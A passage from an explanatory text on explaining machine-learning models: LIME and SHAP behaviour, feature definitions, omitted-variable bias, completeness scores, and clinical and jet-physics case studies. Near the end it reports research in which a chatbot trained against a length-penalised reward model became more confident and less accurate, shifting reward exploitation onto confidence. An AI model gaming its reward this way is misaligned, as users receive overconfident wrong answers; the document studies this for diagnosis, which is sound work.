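Earlier attacks on SHAP manipulated the model or SHAP's comparison data. Buckets are harder to object to because analysts have many legitimate reasons to use them. Hwang and colleagues offer no technical defence, but they recommend that audits also cover how a company prepares its data. They note that they hid only one protected feature at a time and merged race categories in only a few predefined ways, so they did not test what a more thorough search could achieve.

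### When the credit belongs to a range

LIME, unlike SHAP, divides numerical features into ranges by default. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, worked out mathematically what its coefficients mean for tables of numerical data. The software creates each artificial case by picking one of the four default ranges at random for every feature, and then a value within it. If $m$ features have left the range of the original case, the artificial case gets the weight

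$$\pi=\exp\left(-\frac{m}{2\nu^2}\right).$$

The *bandwidth* $\nu$ sets how local the explanation is. With a small bandwidth, almost all the weight goes to cases that share most of the original ranges. Garreau and von Luxburg proved that, with enough artificial cases, the coefficient of feature $j$ settles at a fixed value. Their formula for it can be rearranged into

$$\beta_j=\mathbb{E}_\pi[f\mid j\text{ in its original range}]-\mathbb{E}_\pi[f\mid j\text{ in another range}],$$

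where $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is an average that uses the weights. The proof ignores the penalty in LIME's ridge regression, which makes practically no difference with the default settings and 5,000 artificial cases.

When a feature is divided into ranges, its coefficient applies to a statement such as "age is between 29 and 40", not to age itself. Two people who fall into the same range on every feature get the same explanation, apart from variation due to random sampling, even if the model gives them different scores. A person just across a boundary from them can get a completely different explanation.

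The theory also supports LIME in some respects. For a linear model, LIME's coefficients are proportional to the model's own, and a feature the model ignores gets a coefficient of zero, apart from sampling noise. For tree-based models, however, Garreau and von Luxburg found artefacts that can mislead.

They also show that a coefficient can vanish at certain bandwidths. An interaction between two features is enough to produce this. Suppose a model predicts a patient's risk from age and blood pressure. Keeping age in the patient's own range, instead of moving it to another, raises the predicted risk by 1 point if blood pressure also stays in its range, but lowers it by 0.5 points if blood pressure leaves its range. The coefficient is a weighted average of these two effects, and the bandwidth determines the weights:

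| Bandwidth | Weight on cases where blood pressure stays in its range | Coefficient of the age range |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 71% | 0.57 |
| 1.11 | 33% | 0 |
| 1.22, the default for two features | 32% | −0.02 |
| Very large | 25% | −0.125 |

At the default setting, LIME would give this patient's age a coefficient near zero, although age affects the prediction in both situations. At a bandwidth of 0.5, the coefficient would be clearly positive. Both coefficients are correct averages, but neither shows the interaction.

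### What different readers need from a definition

A feature can usually be defined in several ways, so an investigator needs some basis for choosing a definition. Zytek and colleagues start with who will read the explanation, and distinguish five groups: developers, who build a model; theorists, who study how models work; ethicists, who check fairness and accountability; decision makers, who use the predictions; and people affected by the decisions. Developers and theorists usually want features in the form the model receives. Decision makers and affected people mostly want to relate the explanation to the real world, and ethicists may need either form.

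In 106 research papers that mention interpretable features, Zytek and colleagues found only 30 that defined the term even briefly, and only one that measured interpretability with users. They therefore propose separate properties:

| Property | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Readable | Uses words and codes that the reader recognises | "Age", but not "x12" |
| Human-worded | Uses the reader's natural wording | "Gender: male", not "gender is male: TRUE" |
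| Understandable | Refers to a real quantity that the reader can reason about | Humidity, but not its logarithm |
| Meaningful | The reader has reason to think it is related to the outcome | Horsepower, for a car's top speed |
| Abstract concept | Combines several measurements into a familiar idea | "Participation" in an online course |
| Trackable | The reader can trace it to the raw data | An average heart rate shown with the original signal |
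| Simulatable | The reader can recompute it exactly | "Total miles travelled per year" |

The last two properties are easy to confuse. "Test grade over time" is trackable, since it clearly comes from test grades, but it isn't simulatable, because it could be the slope of a trend line or the difference between the latest grade and the average. These two definitions could get quite different attributions, and a reader who can't recompute the feature can't tell which one the attribution describes.

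Some definitions make a feature easier to understand but less precise. For forest data, Zytek and colleagues suggest replacing an elevation range of 2,525 to 3,192 metres with a named ecological zone, such as "subalpine". They also recommend marking values that software filled in where data were missing. Satellite operators asked for these marks after mistaking filled-in values for measurements.

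Zytek and colleagues acknowledge that explanations that don't use the model's own features may describe the model less accurately. A developer could also exploit the freedom to choose other features. In their example, a model raises a defendant's predicted risk of reoffending if the defendant is Black, and the developer hides the effect of race in a broad feature called "socioeconomic factors". This would be harder to notice than the use of buckets, because the label sounds informative.

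Zytek and colleagues describe their taxonomy as incomplete. It helps an investigator decide what to ask readers, but it gives no way to measure whether a set of features suits those readers.

### Measuring agreement with experts

In *The FIX Benchmark*, Jin, Havaldar and colleagues (2024) tried to measure how well features match the units that experts use. The features were groups of pixels, words or points in time from an input. They worked with experts in cosmology, psychology and medicine, and defined a measure of this match for each of six data sets.

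For the medical images, the match is the overlap between a group and the anatomical structure that fits it best. The overlap is the number of pixels they share divided by the number in at least one of them. For example, a group of 5 pixels that covers 3 of the 4 pixels of a structure has an overlap of 3/6 = 0.5. The other data sets have no marked structures, so the match is calculated with formulas based on the experts' criteria. In maps of the matter in the universe, a group scores well if it contains only dense clusters or only nearly empty regions. In text rated for politeness, it scores well if its words resemble those on published lists of polite and rude expressions.

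The overall score, FIXScore, first gives each pixel or word the average match of all the groups that contain it, or zero if no group does, and then averages over the whole input. A perfect set of groups scores 1 on the medical images. Jin and colleagues tested common methods for dividing images, texts and time series into groups:

| Data | Whole input as one group | Random groups | Best other method |
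|---|---|---|---|
| Gallbladder surgery | 0.465 | 0.108 | 0.364 (Segment Anything, a large segmentation model) |
| Chest X-rays | 0.215 | 0.043 | 0.342 (Quickshift, which joins similar neighbouring pixels) |
| Maps of matter | 0.548 | 0.551 | 0.559 (Watershed, which simulates flooding a landscape) |
| Brightness of astronomical objects over time | 0.015 | 0.036 | 0.262 (clustering) |
| Politeness | 0.607 | 0.648 | 0.685 (single words) |
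| Emotion | 0.010 | 0.030 | 0.118 (single words) |

Scores in different rows are not comparable, because each data set has its own measure of a match. Jin and colleagues conclude that existing methods agree poorly with expert knowledge. The X-ray results support this, since even the best method scores far below a perfect 1.

The surgery results raise doubts about the score. Putting the whole image in one group beat every real method, although such a group doesn't separate the gallbladder from the liver and would be useless to a surgeon. The overlap between the whole image and a structure is the share of the image that the structure fills, so a score of 0.465 means that the largest marked structure filled nearly half of the image on average. FIXScore also averages over pixels, so finding a small but vital structure exactly adds little to a method's score. On the maps of matter, random groups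 did about as well as the best method, so those results are little help in judging which method experts would prefer.

For the X-rays, an automatic segmentation model marked the anatomical structures, so the benchmark compares the groups with radiologists' knowledge only indirectly. Jin and colleagues point out that their criteria don't cover every feature experts use, and that experts may disagree. A high score shows that the groups match the experts' units, but the model being explained may not use those units. The benchmark also doesn't cover computed quantities such as jet mass.

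### Features with a judgement built in

Some familiar expert terms combine several measurements using weights chosen by people. For example, the "threats" score of the chess program Stockfish, one of the features used to explain AlphaZero, combines several kinds of attack on the opponent's pieces into one number. Stockfish's developers decided what counts as a threat and how much weight each kind gets.

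A low attribution for such a feature is ambiguous. The model may ignore threats, or it may respond to them but weigh them differently from Stockfish. Suppose a composite feature is the sum $c=a+b$ of two unrelated measurements with equal variance, and a linear surrogate uses only $c$ to predict a model's output:

| Model's output | Share of variance that the composite explains (R²) |
|---|---|
| $a+b$ | 1 |
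| $3a+b$ | 0.8 |
| $a$ | 0.5 |
| $a-b$ | 0 |

In every row, the output depends entirely on the measurements in the composite. The composite still gets zero attribution for the last model, because $b$ lowers that model's output but raises the composite. A low attribution for "threats" could similarly mean that the threats that matter in AlphaZero's evaluation differ from those that matter in Stockfish's. Attribution for threats may also go to other scores on the list that overlap with it, such as king safety.

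High attributions can be ambiguous too. In their forest data, Zytek and colleagues combine morning, noon and afternoon measurements of sunlight into one feature called "light level". A patch of forest with the values 156, 231 and 211 and another with 228, 229 and 187 both get the label "high", although the first is much darker in the morning. If a model used only morning light, "light level" could still get a high attribution, and a reader would probably conclude that total light matters.

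An investigator can list a composite feature's components separately to see which ones the model's output varies with. But this split can change the credit of every other feature, as in the reference example, so it is useful to compute the attributions both ways. If the composite gets little credit and its components get a lot, the model probably combines them differently from the person who defined the composite.

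### What to report about the features

Sarpong and Commey propose a checklist of ten items for anyone who publishes attributions. One item covers what counts as a feature, how the investigator grouped the features, and whether the displayed credits are signed, rescaled or cut off below some threshold. Others cover the reference data, the choice of $v$ and the known weaknesses that apply to the case. They present the list as a proposal, not an accepted standard.

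Their example shows that the item on features needs a detailed answer. For a model of credit risk, they describe the features only as "the 14 tabular columns of the credit dataset", which would also be true if a lender had sorted age into carefully chosen buckets. They give more detail on other items, reporting 1,000 reference cases and a correlation of 0.71 between income and debt-to-income ratio, and warning that the method understates the joint effect of these two features.

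Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, want the provider of an explanation to state which conclusions it supports. In their main example, a doctor sees that age has a SHAP value of −0.22 in a heart disease prediction for a 43-year-old patient, and a value of zero for a 53-year-old. The doctor may infer that the model would give the patient a higher risk at 53.

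This inference can be wrong because changing a patient's age can also change the credits of the other features. For instance, the model might treat chest pain during exercise as a risk only at certain ages. In one case from the paper, the credit for age rose with age among similar patients, but one patient's predicted risk fell when the researchers raised only that patient's age.

An explanation card adds a check for this. It takes the patient's 50 nearest neighbours in the data, varies the age of each while keeping the other features fixed, and plots the largest and smallest changes in the prediction. If the two are close, the doctor can read the credits for age roughly as effects of age on the prediction. If they are far apart, the card includes a warning against this reading. The check works when the effects of the model's features are approximately additive near the patient.

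A provider can easily vary age alone in a table. For word count or jet mass, the provider would also have to state on the card the rule for editing the input.

Günther and colleagues argue that such cards could help providers comply with Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for their users to interpret the output. This requirement applies to stand-alone systems from December 2027 and to those in certain regulated products from August 2028. But a card moves responsibility to the provider, and in the scenario Hwang and colleagues describe, the provider has a reason to hide information.

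Neither proposal explicitly asks for the results under other definitions of the same feature. For an essay grader, a full statement about word count might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Exact definition | Number of strings separated by spaces, without the title and list of references, with the program code attached |
| Scale | Words, neither standardised nor sorted into buckets |
| Reference data | 10,000 essays from the same examination, with an average of 400 words |
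| Alternatives tried | Number of sentences, logarithm of the word count and buckets of 100 words. Length ranked between first and third of ten features |

The last entry shows how much the result depends on the definition. If length ranked anywhere from first to ninth depending on how it was defined, its rank under any one definition would mean very little. Since a provider can leave out definitions that give unfavourable results, an auditor also needs the raw inputs and the code to try others.

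## How omitted features distort an explanation, and how to detect it

Trying several definitions of a feature doesn't help if the quantity that matters isn't on the list in any form. Part of the missing quantity's influence ends up in the residual, and the rest is attributed to listed features that correlate with it.

### A scorer with one feature missing

Suppose a program scores essays by the formula $f=L+2C$, where $L$ is an essay's length and $C$ its number of citations. Both are standardised and jointly normal, with a correlation of 0.5. An investigator who doesn't know the formula lists only length as a feature and fits a linear surrogate to the scores.

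With a single standardised feature and an output that averages zero, the coefficient is the average product of the two. The average of $L^2$ is 1 and the average of $LC$ is the correlation, so

$$b_L=\mathbb{E}[L\,f]=\mathbb{E}[L^2]+2\,\mathbb{E}[LC]=1+2\times 0.5=2.$$

The scores have a variance of $1^2+2^2+2\times1\times2\times0.5=7$, and the surrogate's predictions, $2L$, have a variance of 4. The surrogate therefore explains 4/7 of the variance, or 57%. The residual, $2C-L$, has the remaining variance of 3.

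The coefficient is twice what the program uses. Essays one standard deviation longer than average have, on average, half a standard deviation more citations. These add 2 × 0.5 = 1 point, which the surrogate credits to length. In general,

$$\text{coefficient}=\text{own effect}+\text{effect of the omitted feature}\times\text{its slope on the listed feature}.$$

Statisticians call the second term omitted variable bias. *Visual Polarization Measurement Using Counterfactual Image Generation* (2025) derives a bias of this form for studies that reduce images to extracted features and lose the images' other content.

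The size of the error depends on the essays as well as the program. The table keeps the formula $L+2C$ and changes only the correlation between length and citations:

| Correlation of length and citations | Coefficient of length | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | −0.6 | 20% |
| −0.5 | 0 | 0% |
| 0 | 1 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 57% |
| 0.9 | 2.8 | 91% |

The surrogate's coefficient for length is correct only when length is uncorrelated with the omitted feature, and in that case the surrogate explains just 20% of the variance. The surrogate that explains 91% of the variance estimates the effect of length at nearly three times its true size. At a correlation of −0.5, length would appear to have no effect, although it increases the program's output.

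Suppose the investigator sees the 43% residual and adds another feature, $H$, the share of hedging words such as "perhaps". The program ignores hedging, but academic writers both hedge and cite, so $H$ has a correlation of 0.6 with $C$. Its correlation with $L$ is 0, which means we can calculate the two coefficients separately. Length keeps its 2, and hedging gets

$$b_H=\mathbb{E}[H\,f]=\mathbb{E}[HL]+2\,\mathbb{E}[HC]=0+2\times0.6=1.2.$$

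The predictions $2L+1.2H$ have a variance of 4 + 1.44 = 5.44, which is 78% of 7.

| Feature list | Length | Citations | Hedging | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 2 | not listed | not listed | 57% |
| Length, hedging | 2 | not listed | 1.2 | 78% |
| Length, citations, hedging | 1 | 2 | 0 | 100% |

Adding hedging improved the fit by 21 percentage points, but neither coefficient now matches what the program uses. A student who added "perhaps" to every paragraph would gain nothing, and one who wrote a longer essay with the same number of citations would gain half of what the surrogate predicts. The coefficients still describe association correctly, and conditional Shapley values would give the two features the same credits.

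The new residual is twice the part of $C$ that length and hedging can't predict. That part has a variance of 1 − 0.25 − 0.36 = 0.39, so the residual has a variance of 4 × 0.39 = 1.56, or 22% of the total. The residual measures only the part of the missing feature that the listed features can't predict. If the investigator kept adding features other than citations until the list predicted 98% of the variance in citations, the surrogate would explain 99% of the variance in the scores.

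A large residual means that the feature list is missing something or that the surrogate's formula is too simple. If the residual is small, the surrogate can reproduce the model's outputs from the listed features on inputs like those in the data, but the model itself may not use those features.

Race could play the same role in explanations of COMPAS as hedging does here. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) gives this warning about a linear model that the news organisation ProPublica fitted to the tool's scores.

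### Telling a missing feature from a poor fit

Another essay scorer, $g=2L-1.22L^2$, uses only length and rewards it up to a point. A linear surrogate for $g$ gives length a coefficient of 2 and explains 57% of the variance, because $L$ and $L^2$ are uncorrelated when $L$ is normal. The coefficient and R² are the same as for $f$, even though the feature list omits nothing that $g$ uses.

To tell the two cases apart, an investigator can fit a flexible model, such as a random forest, to the same outputs using the same features. For $g$, the flexible model can learn the curve and explain nearly all the variance on held-out essays. For $f$, it still explains about 57%, because the best possible prediction from length alone is the average score of essays with that length, and these averages already lie on a straight line.

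Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018), in *Distill-and-Compare*, fitted surrogates of increasing flexibility to several risk scores. Besides COMPAS, these included the loan ratings of Lending Club, an online lending company, and a Chicago Police score for the probability that someone will be involved in a shooting. The table shows the root-mean-square error, which is roughly the typical error in score points:

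| Score and its scale | Linear | One curve per feature | Curves and pairwise interactions | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, 1–10 | 2.11 | 2.01 | 2.00 | 2.02 |
| Lending Club, 2–36 | 3.27 | 2.60 | 2.52 | 2.48 |
| Chicago Police, 0–500 | 17.4 | 17.2 | 16.5 | 14.0 |

For Lending Club and the Chicago Police, the random forest's error was 20 to 24% lower than the linear model's, so assuming linear relationships caused part of the linear model's error. For COMPAS, the random forest was hardly more accurate. An error of 2 points is large on a scale of 1 to 10. If the scores were spread evenly, always guessing the average would give an error of 2.9, so the best surrogate would explain only about half of the variance.

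A flexible model can also fail because it has too few examples. The COMPAS data cover fewer than 7,000 people, so Tan and colleagues varied the amount of data. Adding 3,000 people lowered the error only from 2.00 to 1.98, and cutting the training data to 1,000 people raised it only to 2.1. They concluded that missing features were a more pressing problem for COMPAS than a lack of data.

The same plateau can also occur when a model gives different outputs for the same input, because no feature can predict this variation. An investigator who can query the model can measure the variation by running some inputs twice. A plateau can also occur when a listed feature is too coarse. If the list contains length only in buckets of 500 words, length within a bucket is effectively a missing feature.

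### The completeness score

*Completeness* is the degree to which someone can recover the model's outputs from the feature list alone. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, define a score for it. Their concepts are directions in a network's internal values, like the regression concept vectors for the cell nuclei, but the idea carries over to any feature list. The procedure has four steps:

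1. Split the network into a first part, which turns an input $x$ into internal values, and a second part, $h$, which turns these values into a probability for each label.
2. For each input, compute the concept scores $v_c(x)$, which record how strongly each concept is present in each part of the input.
3. Train a small network $g$ to convert the concept scores back into internal values, which $h$ then processes as usual.
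4. Compare the accuracy of these predictions with the accuracy of the original network.

The score is

$$\eta=\frac{\sup_g P\bigl[y=\arg\max_{y'}h_{y'}(g(v_c(x)))\bigr]-a_r}{P\bigl[y=\arg\max_{y'}f_{y'}(x)\bigr]-a_r},$$

where $y$ is the true label, $a_r$ is the accuracy of random guessing, and $\sup_g$ means that $g$ should be the best possible conversion. If the network is right in 90% of cases, guessing in 50%, and the predictions from the concepts in 70%, the score is (0.7 − 0.5)/(0.9 − 0.5) = 0.5.

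One missing concept can reduce the score to zero. In an example by Yeh and colleagues, each concept is present with a probability of one half, independently of the others, and the model's answer depends on whether the number of concepts present is odd or even. If there are ten concepts and the list includes only nine, the answer can be predicted no better than chance, so the score is 0. Adding the tenth raises it to 1. A score of 0.5 therefore doesn't mean that half of the relevant features are on the list. Yeh and colleagues also divide the score among the concepts using Shapley values, which would give each of the ten 0.1 in this example.

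This example also shows why $g$ should be flexible, since a linear surrogate would explain none of the variance even with all ten concepts. Yeh and colleagues train a network with 500 hidden units for $g$. Training may not find the best conversion, so a low score can result from $g$ rather than from an incomplete list.

The formula measures agreement with the true labels rather than with the model's predictions. Suppose a network with two labels is right in 80% of cases, and the predictions from the concepts are also right in 80%, but the two are never wrong on the same input. The score is then 1, although the two sets of predictions agree in only 60% of cases. Replacing $y$ with the model's own label is better for explaining the model's behaviour. The denominator then becomes $1-a_r$, and the score becomes a classification counterpart of a flexible surrogate's R².

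A high score shows that the listed features contain enough information to recover the model's predictions. Like a high R², it does not show that the model uses those features. For example, a list of every word in an essay, with its position, would be complete for any essay grader but would not explain the grades.

The score is most useful as a warning not to stop adding concepts too early. Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022), in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, point out that testing concepts one at a time shows only whether each is related to the prediction. Several may be mildly related even though nobody has thought of the main one. They suggest that users label more concepts if the whole set scores low.

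### Comparing the surrogate's errors with real outcomes

If the data on a model's past scores also include real outcomes, such as whether a borrower defaulted, those outcomes can reveal a missing feature. Tan and colleagues fit two models to the same features and people. The *mimic model* is a surrogate that predicts the black box's score, and the *outcome model* predicts the real outcome.

Suppose the score and the outcome both depend on a feature that isn't in the data. People with an unusually high value of this feature will have higher scores than the mimic model predicts and worse outcomes than the outcome model predicts. The errors of the two models will therefore be positively correlated, and the test checks for this correlation.

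In the essay example, suppose the true outcome is a teacher's grade, $L+C+\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is random noise with variance 1. With only length on the list, the mimic model's error is $2(C-0.5L)$ and the outcome model's error is $(C-0.5L)+\varepsilon$. Both errors contain the part of citations that length can't predict, and their correlation is 0.65. If the teacher's grades are noisier, so that $\varepsilon$ has variance 25, the correlation falls to 0.17. The mimic model's error is unchanged, so the size of the correlation doesn't measure how important the missing feature is.

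The 95% confidence interval for the correlation was 0.10 to 0.13 for COMPAS. The upper limits were no higher than 0.03 for Chicago Police, Lending Club and Stop-and-Frisk (a score for stops by the New York police). Tan and colleagues conclude that the COMPAS data probably lack at least one key feature, and they find little or no evidence of this for the other three. Although the COMPAS correlation is weak, the omission could still be large, because an outcome such as rearrest depends heavily on chance.

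The negative result for Stop-and-Frisk is certainly correct, because researchers had published the score's formula. It gives 3 points if an officer stopped someone for carrying a suspicious object, 1 point for the sight or sound of criminal activity, and 1 point for a bulge in the clothing. From 126,457 stops with 40 features, the mimic model recovered these weights and gave every other feature zero. The Chicago data had 16 features, and the police say the score uses 8 of them. The mimic model gave importance only to those 8 and none to the others, including race and sex, although the outcome model found the unused features informative. A surrogate can therefore separate used features from unused ones when the list contains everything the model uses, as in the last row of the essay table.

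The positive result for COMPAS has no such confirmation because COMPAS's inputs are secret. A useful check would be to delete the suspicious-object feature from the Stop-and-Frisk data and see whether the test detects the omission.

The test is also limited to features that both influence the score and predict the outcome, as Tan and colleagues note. If the teacher's grade in the example were $L+\varepsilon$, citations would have no bearing on quality, and the two models' errors would be uncorrelated even though the mimic model would still miss 43% of the variance in the program's scores. This is a serious limitation for an audit, because an irrelevant feature that moves the scores is what an auditor most wants to find. An auditor could still tell from the mimic model's low fidelity that something is missing, so the test can't replace a fidelity check.

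The test can also give false alarms. If the score and the outcome both depend on length through the same curve, and both models use straight lines, their errors will correlate even though no feature is missing. An investigator can guard against this by using flexible models, since the test doesn't require interpretable ones. A problem that is harder to fix arises if the audit data include cases the black box was trained on. If the black box has memorised some of the chance variation in those outcomes, its scores will contain that variation too, and the two models' errors will share it.

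A missing feature also makes the comparison between the two COMPAS models harder to interpret. The mimic model gave African Americans a higher risk than the outcome model did, and white defendants a lower one. It also gave women a higher risk than their outcomes justified, and people aged 18 and 19 a low risk that their outcomes didn't support. Tan and colleagues suggest that such differences may arise because there is little data for some groups, because COMPAS has a simpler or more complex form than the outcome model, or because it uses features that the data lack. Since their test points to a missing feature, the comparison can't establish how much of the difference for race comes from COMPAS's treatment of race.

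### A network that reads one blood value

Hagmann, Schamoni and Riezler (2023), in *Validity problems in clinical machine learning by indirect data labeling*, studied a case in which the right feature is known. Doctors rate liver failure in intensive care from 0 to 4, and the rating depends only on bilirubin, a substance in the blood. Up to 1.2 milligrams per decilitre gives 0 points, and more than 11.9 gives 4. The researchers trained a neural network to predict this rating from 43 measurements of 620 patients, including bilirubin, and it was right in 97% of the test cases.

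They then fitted a surrogate to the network's predictions, with one curve for each of five features: bilirubin, platelet count, urine output and two measurements of circulation. With bilirubin included, the surrogate explained 99% of the variation. The curve for bilirubin followed the steps of the official definition, and the other four curves were flat. Without bilirubin, the surrogate explained 40%, and the other four features all had a clear influence.

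A doctor who saw only the list without bilirubin would see four medically plausible factors, all of them proxies. The 60% residual would be the only sign of a problem. If the list had included a few more measurements that rise and fall with bilirubin, the residual could have been much smaller.

Because bilirubin is an input to the network, the researchers could also change it directly. When they set every patient's bilirubin to the average, the network predicted a rating of 0 in 99.7% of cases and its accuracy fell to 76.3%, about what it would achieve by always predicting 0. This confirms that the network relied on bilirubin and had learned almost nothing from the other 42 measurements.

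Hagmann and colleagues trained another network without bilirubin, so it couldn't use bilirubin, just as the essay program doesn't use hedging. A surrogate with four of the network's inputs explained 34% of its predictions, and adding bilirubin raised this to 39%. Bilirubin probably stood in for some of the inputs that the surrogate left out.

If adding one feature flattens the curves of all the others, reducing their contributions to zero, the researchers conclude that the others were proxies. They prove that this test works with enough data if the list contains every feature the labels depend on and the dependence is a sum of one curve per feature. Two of their examples, which explain the official ratings instead of a network, show what happens when these conditions don't hold.

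The rating for kidney failure is the higher of two values, one based on blood creatinine and one on urine output. The surrogate had both measurements as features but explained only 95% of the variation, because it is a sum of curves and can't express a maximum. The remaining 5% came from the surrogate's form rather than a missing feature.

The official definition of sepsis requires a suspected infection and an organ failure score of at least 2. A surrogate that used only suspected infection explained 98% of the variation, and adding the organ failure score contributed nothing. Of 28,122 observations with an infection, only 522 had a score below 2, so the second condition almost never made a difference. The residual was therefore only 2% even though the surrogate omitted a necessary part of the definition. The same explanation would fail in a ward where many infected patients have scores below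 2.

### What people's ratings depend on

Features can also be omitted because a survey didn't cover them. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* explains people's ratings rather than a model's output, but the regression and its difficulties are the same. Before talking to several chatbots, 1,396 participants said how much they valued seven attributes of an answer, such as factuality, safety, creativity and helpfulness. They then rated 29,347 answers. The researchers computed twelve features of each answer, seven designed to match the attributes in the survey and five for properties it didn't cover.

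Length, one of the five, had the largest coefficient of all twelve features, at 5.6 points. Relevance to the prompt was the strongest of the seven features designed to match the survey, at 3.7 points. Phrases that express caution, meant to represent safety, had a coefficient of almost zero.

| Features in the regression | Variance explained among answers to the same prompt |
|---|---|
| Chatbot and order of presentation | 19.5% |
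| The same, and the seven features that match the survey | 22.6% |
| The same, and the five that the survey left out | 23.1% |
| All of these | 25.6% |

The twelve features together add 6.1 percentage points, and an investigator who took the feature list from the survey would have missed about half of that gain.

People may reward length itself, or length may be a proxy for a quality that the survey asked about but the researchers measured badly. Participants perceived longer answers as more factual and informative, but the feature designed to capture this quality, the density of numbers and names, was barely related to that perception. The apparent effect of length could therefore be due to informativeness. However, participants who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations gave length less weight in their ratings, which suggests that many participants also respond to length itself.

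About three quarters of the variance in ratings remains unexplained, but the regression can't separate the effect of missing features from inconsistency in the ratings, since people may well rate the same answer differently on different days. Correctness is one important candidate that is certainly missing, because nobody independently checked the answers. The researchers included length from the start and had already seen an association between length and ratings in their preliminary checks, so the residual didn't lead them to it.

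### Correcting one feature and shifting another

Developers who learn that a reward model favours long answers often try to remove this preference. An omitted feature can then distort the model as well as its explanation. Suppose the developers of the essay program list only length, find a coefficient of 2 and subtract $2L$ from every score. The new program computes

$$f-2L=2C-L.$$

On the original essays, the corrected scores, $2C-L$, have no correlation with length, because 2 × 0.5 − 1 = 0. But of two essays with the same number of citations, the program now gives the shorter one a higher score. The right correction would have been to subtract $L$, which leaves $2C$. These scores still have a correlation of 0.5 with length, so someone checking for correlation would wrongly conclude that the program still favours long essays. The training penalty proposed by Ye, Zheng and Zhang, which discourages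 correlation with length, would also favour $2C-L$ over $2C$.

Students who optimise for the new program will write shorter essays with more citations. If citations are only loosely related to quality, the developers have replaced one bias with two others.

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, report a shift of this kind in a language model. They trained a small chatbot, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with a reward model and subtracted a penalty proportional to the length of the answer. They repeated the training four times for each of three penalty strengths, including zero:

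| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length, in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Confidence that the chatbot expresses | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open-ended factual questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The chatbot's answers became shorter, as intended, but also more confident and less often right. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so developers who tested only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have seen a success. Flattery didn't reliably change either.

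Without the penalty, training left confidence and accuracy at their original levels, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. It is less clear how. Lamparth and colleagues say that the training pressure moved from length to confidence, because reward models tend to favour confident answers. But hedges and the reasoning that helps to find the right answer both take up space, so the chatbot might have dropped them just to be brief. The experiment also covers only one small chatbot and one reward model.

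They also tested published corrections without retraining a chatbot, by using five reward models to pick the best of several answers before and after each correction. When they pooled the answers to all prompts, one correction reduced the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04. But among answers to the same prompt, the four strongest reward models now gave shorter answers higher rewards, and in three of them this relation was stronger than the original relation with length. The essay program with the scores $2C-L$ has the same fault, a correlation near zero that hides a penalty on length.

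Lamparth and colleagues prove that no measurement on a fixed set of test answers can rule out such failures, even if it includes the true quality of every answer. Their proof constructs four cases that share the same reward model, correction and test answers, and differ only in the chatbot at the start of training. In the first case, quality improves and no other unwanted feature changes. In the second, quality improves but another unwanted feature shifts. In the third, another unwanted feature shifts and quality doesn't improve, and in the fourth, quality falls without such a shift. The test results are identical in all four cases because the test answers don't come from the chatbots that the training produces.

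Researchers can distinguish these outcomes by training a chatbot with and without the correction, then measuring the quality of the new answers and a panel of other features. Lamparth and colleagues recommend measuring at least length, confidence and flattery, and repeating the test with at least two different starting chatbots. They surveyed 30 published corrections and found none with enough reported results to show that it had removed a bias without shifting it. For twelve of them, the results showed that quality improved after training but didn't cover the other features.

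The panel is itself a feature list, so it can omit features too. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that passing the test shows only that the measured features did not shift, and that training can still exploit any feature outside the panel.

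## Finding the features that were left out

Low fidelity can show that the feature list is missing something, but not what is missing. One way to find the missing feature is to collect the cases where the black box and the listed features lead to different decisions, then search a large set of candidates for one that matches the black box on those cases. Faucett, Thaler and Whiteson developed this method to explain why their jet classifier network was slightly more accurate than the six standard jet quantities combined.

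### Measuring accuracy and agreement

Faucett and colleagues compared two classifiers. One is a neural network that receives the grid of detector cells. The other is a smaller network that receives only the six quantities. Both give a jet $x$ a higher output the more it resembles a W boson jet. They measured accuracy by the *area under the curve* (AUC), the same measure as the ROC-AUC of the reward models. Here it is the chance that a random W boson jet gets a higher output than a random ordinary one:

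$$\mathrm{AUC}[f]=\int dx\,dx'\,p_{\text{W}}(x)\,p_{\text{ord}}(x')\,\Theta\bigl(f(x)-f(x')\bigr).$$

Here $p_{\text{W}}$ and $p_{\text{ord}}$ are the distributions of the two kinds of jet, and $\Theta$ is 1 if its argument is at least zero and 0 otherwise. The AUC is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0.5 for guessing. The grid network reached 0.9531 and the six quantities 0.9504. The difference of 0.0027 is small, but it is nine times its estimated uncertainty.

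Two classifiers with the same AUC can still make different mistakes. The researchers therefore also defined the *average decision ordering* (ADO), the probability that two classifiers $f$ and $g$ put such a pair in the same order, whether or not the order is right:

$$\mathrm{ADO}[f,g]=\int dx\,dx'\,p_{\text{W}}(x)\,p_{\text{ord}}(x')\,\Theta\bigl([f(x)-f(x')]\,[g(x)-g(x')]\bigr).$$

Suppose there are only four jets, with these outputs:

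| Jet | Kind | Grid network | Six quantities |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | W boson | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| B | W boson | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| C | Ordinary | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| D | Ordinary | 0.2 | 0.2 |

There are four pairs, each with one W boson jet and one ordinary jet. The grid network misorders only B and C, and the six quantities misorder only A and C, so both have an AUC of 0.75. They order just two of the four pairs the same way, which gives an ADO of 0.5, the value for two unrelated classifiers.

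The ADO depends only on the order of the outputs. This suits classification, because a change that preserves the order, such as squaring every positive output, doesn't affect which jets a threshold can separate. R² would fall after such a change, indicating a loss of fidelity.

### Searching the disputed pairs

The search needs a library of candidates. Faucett and colleagues used *energy flow polynomials*, which are sums over groups of detector cells. A simple one is

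$$\sum_a\sum_b z_a^{\kappa}\,z_b^{\kappa}\,\theta_{ab}^{\beta},$$

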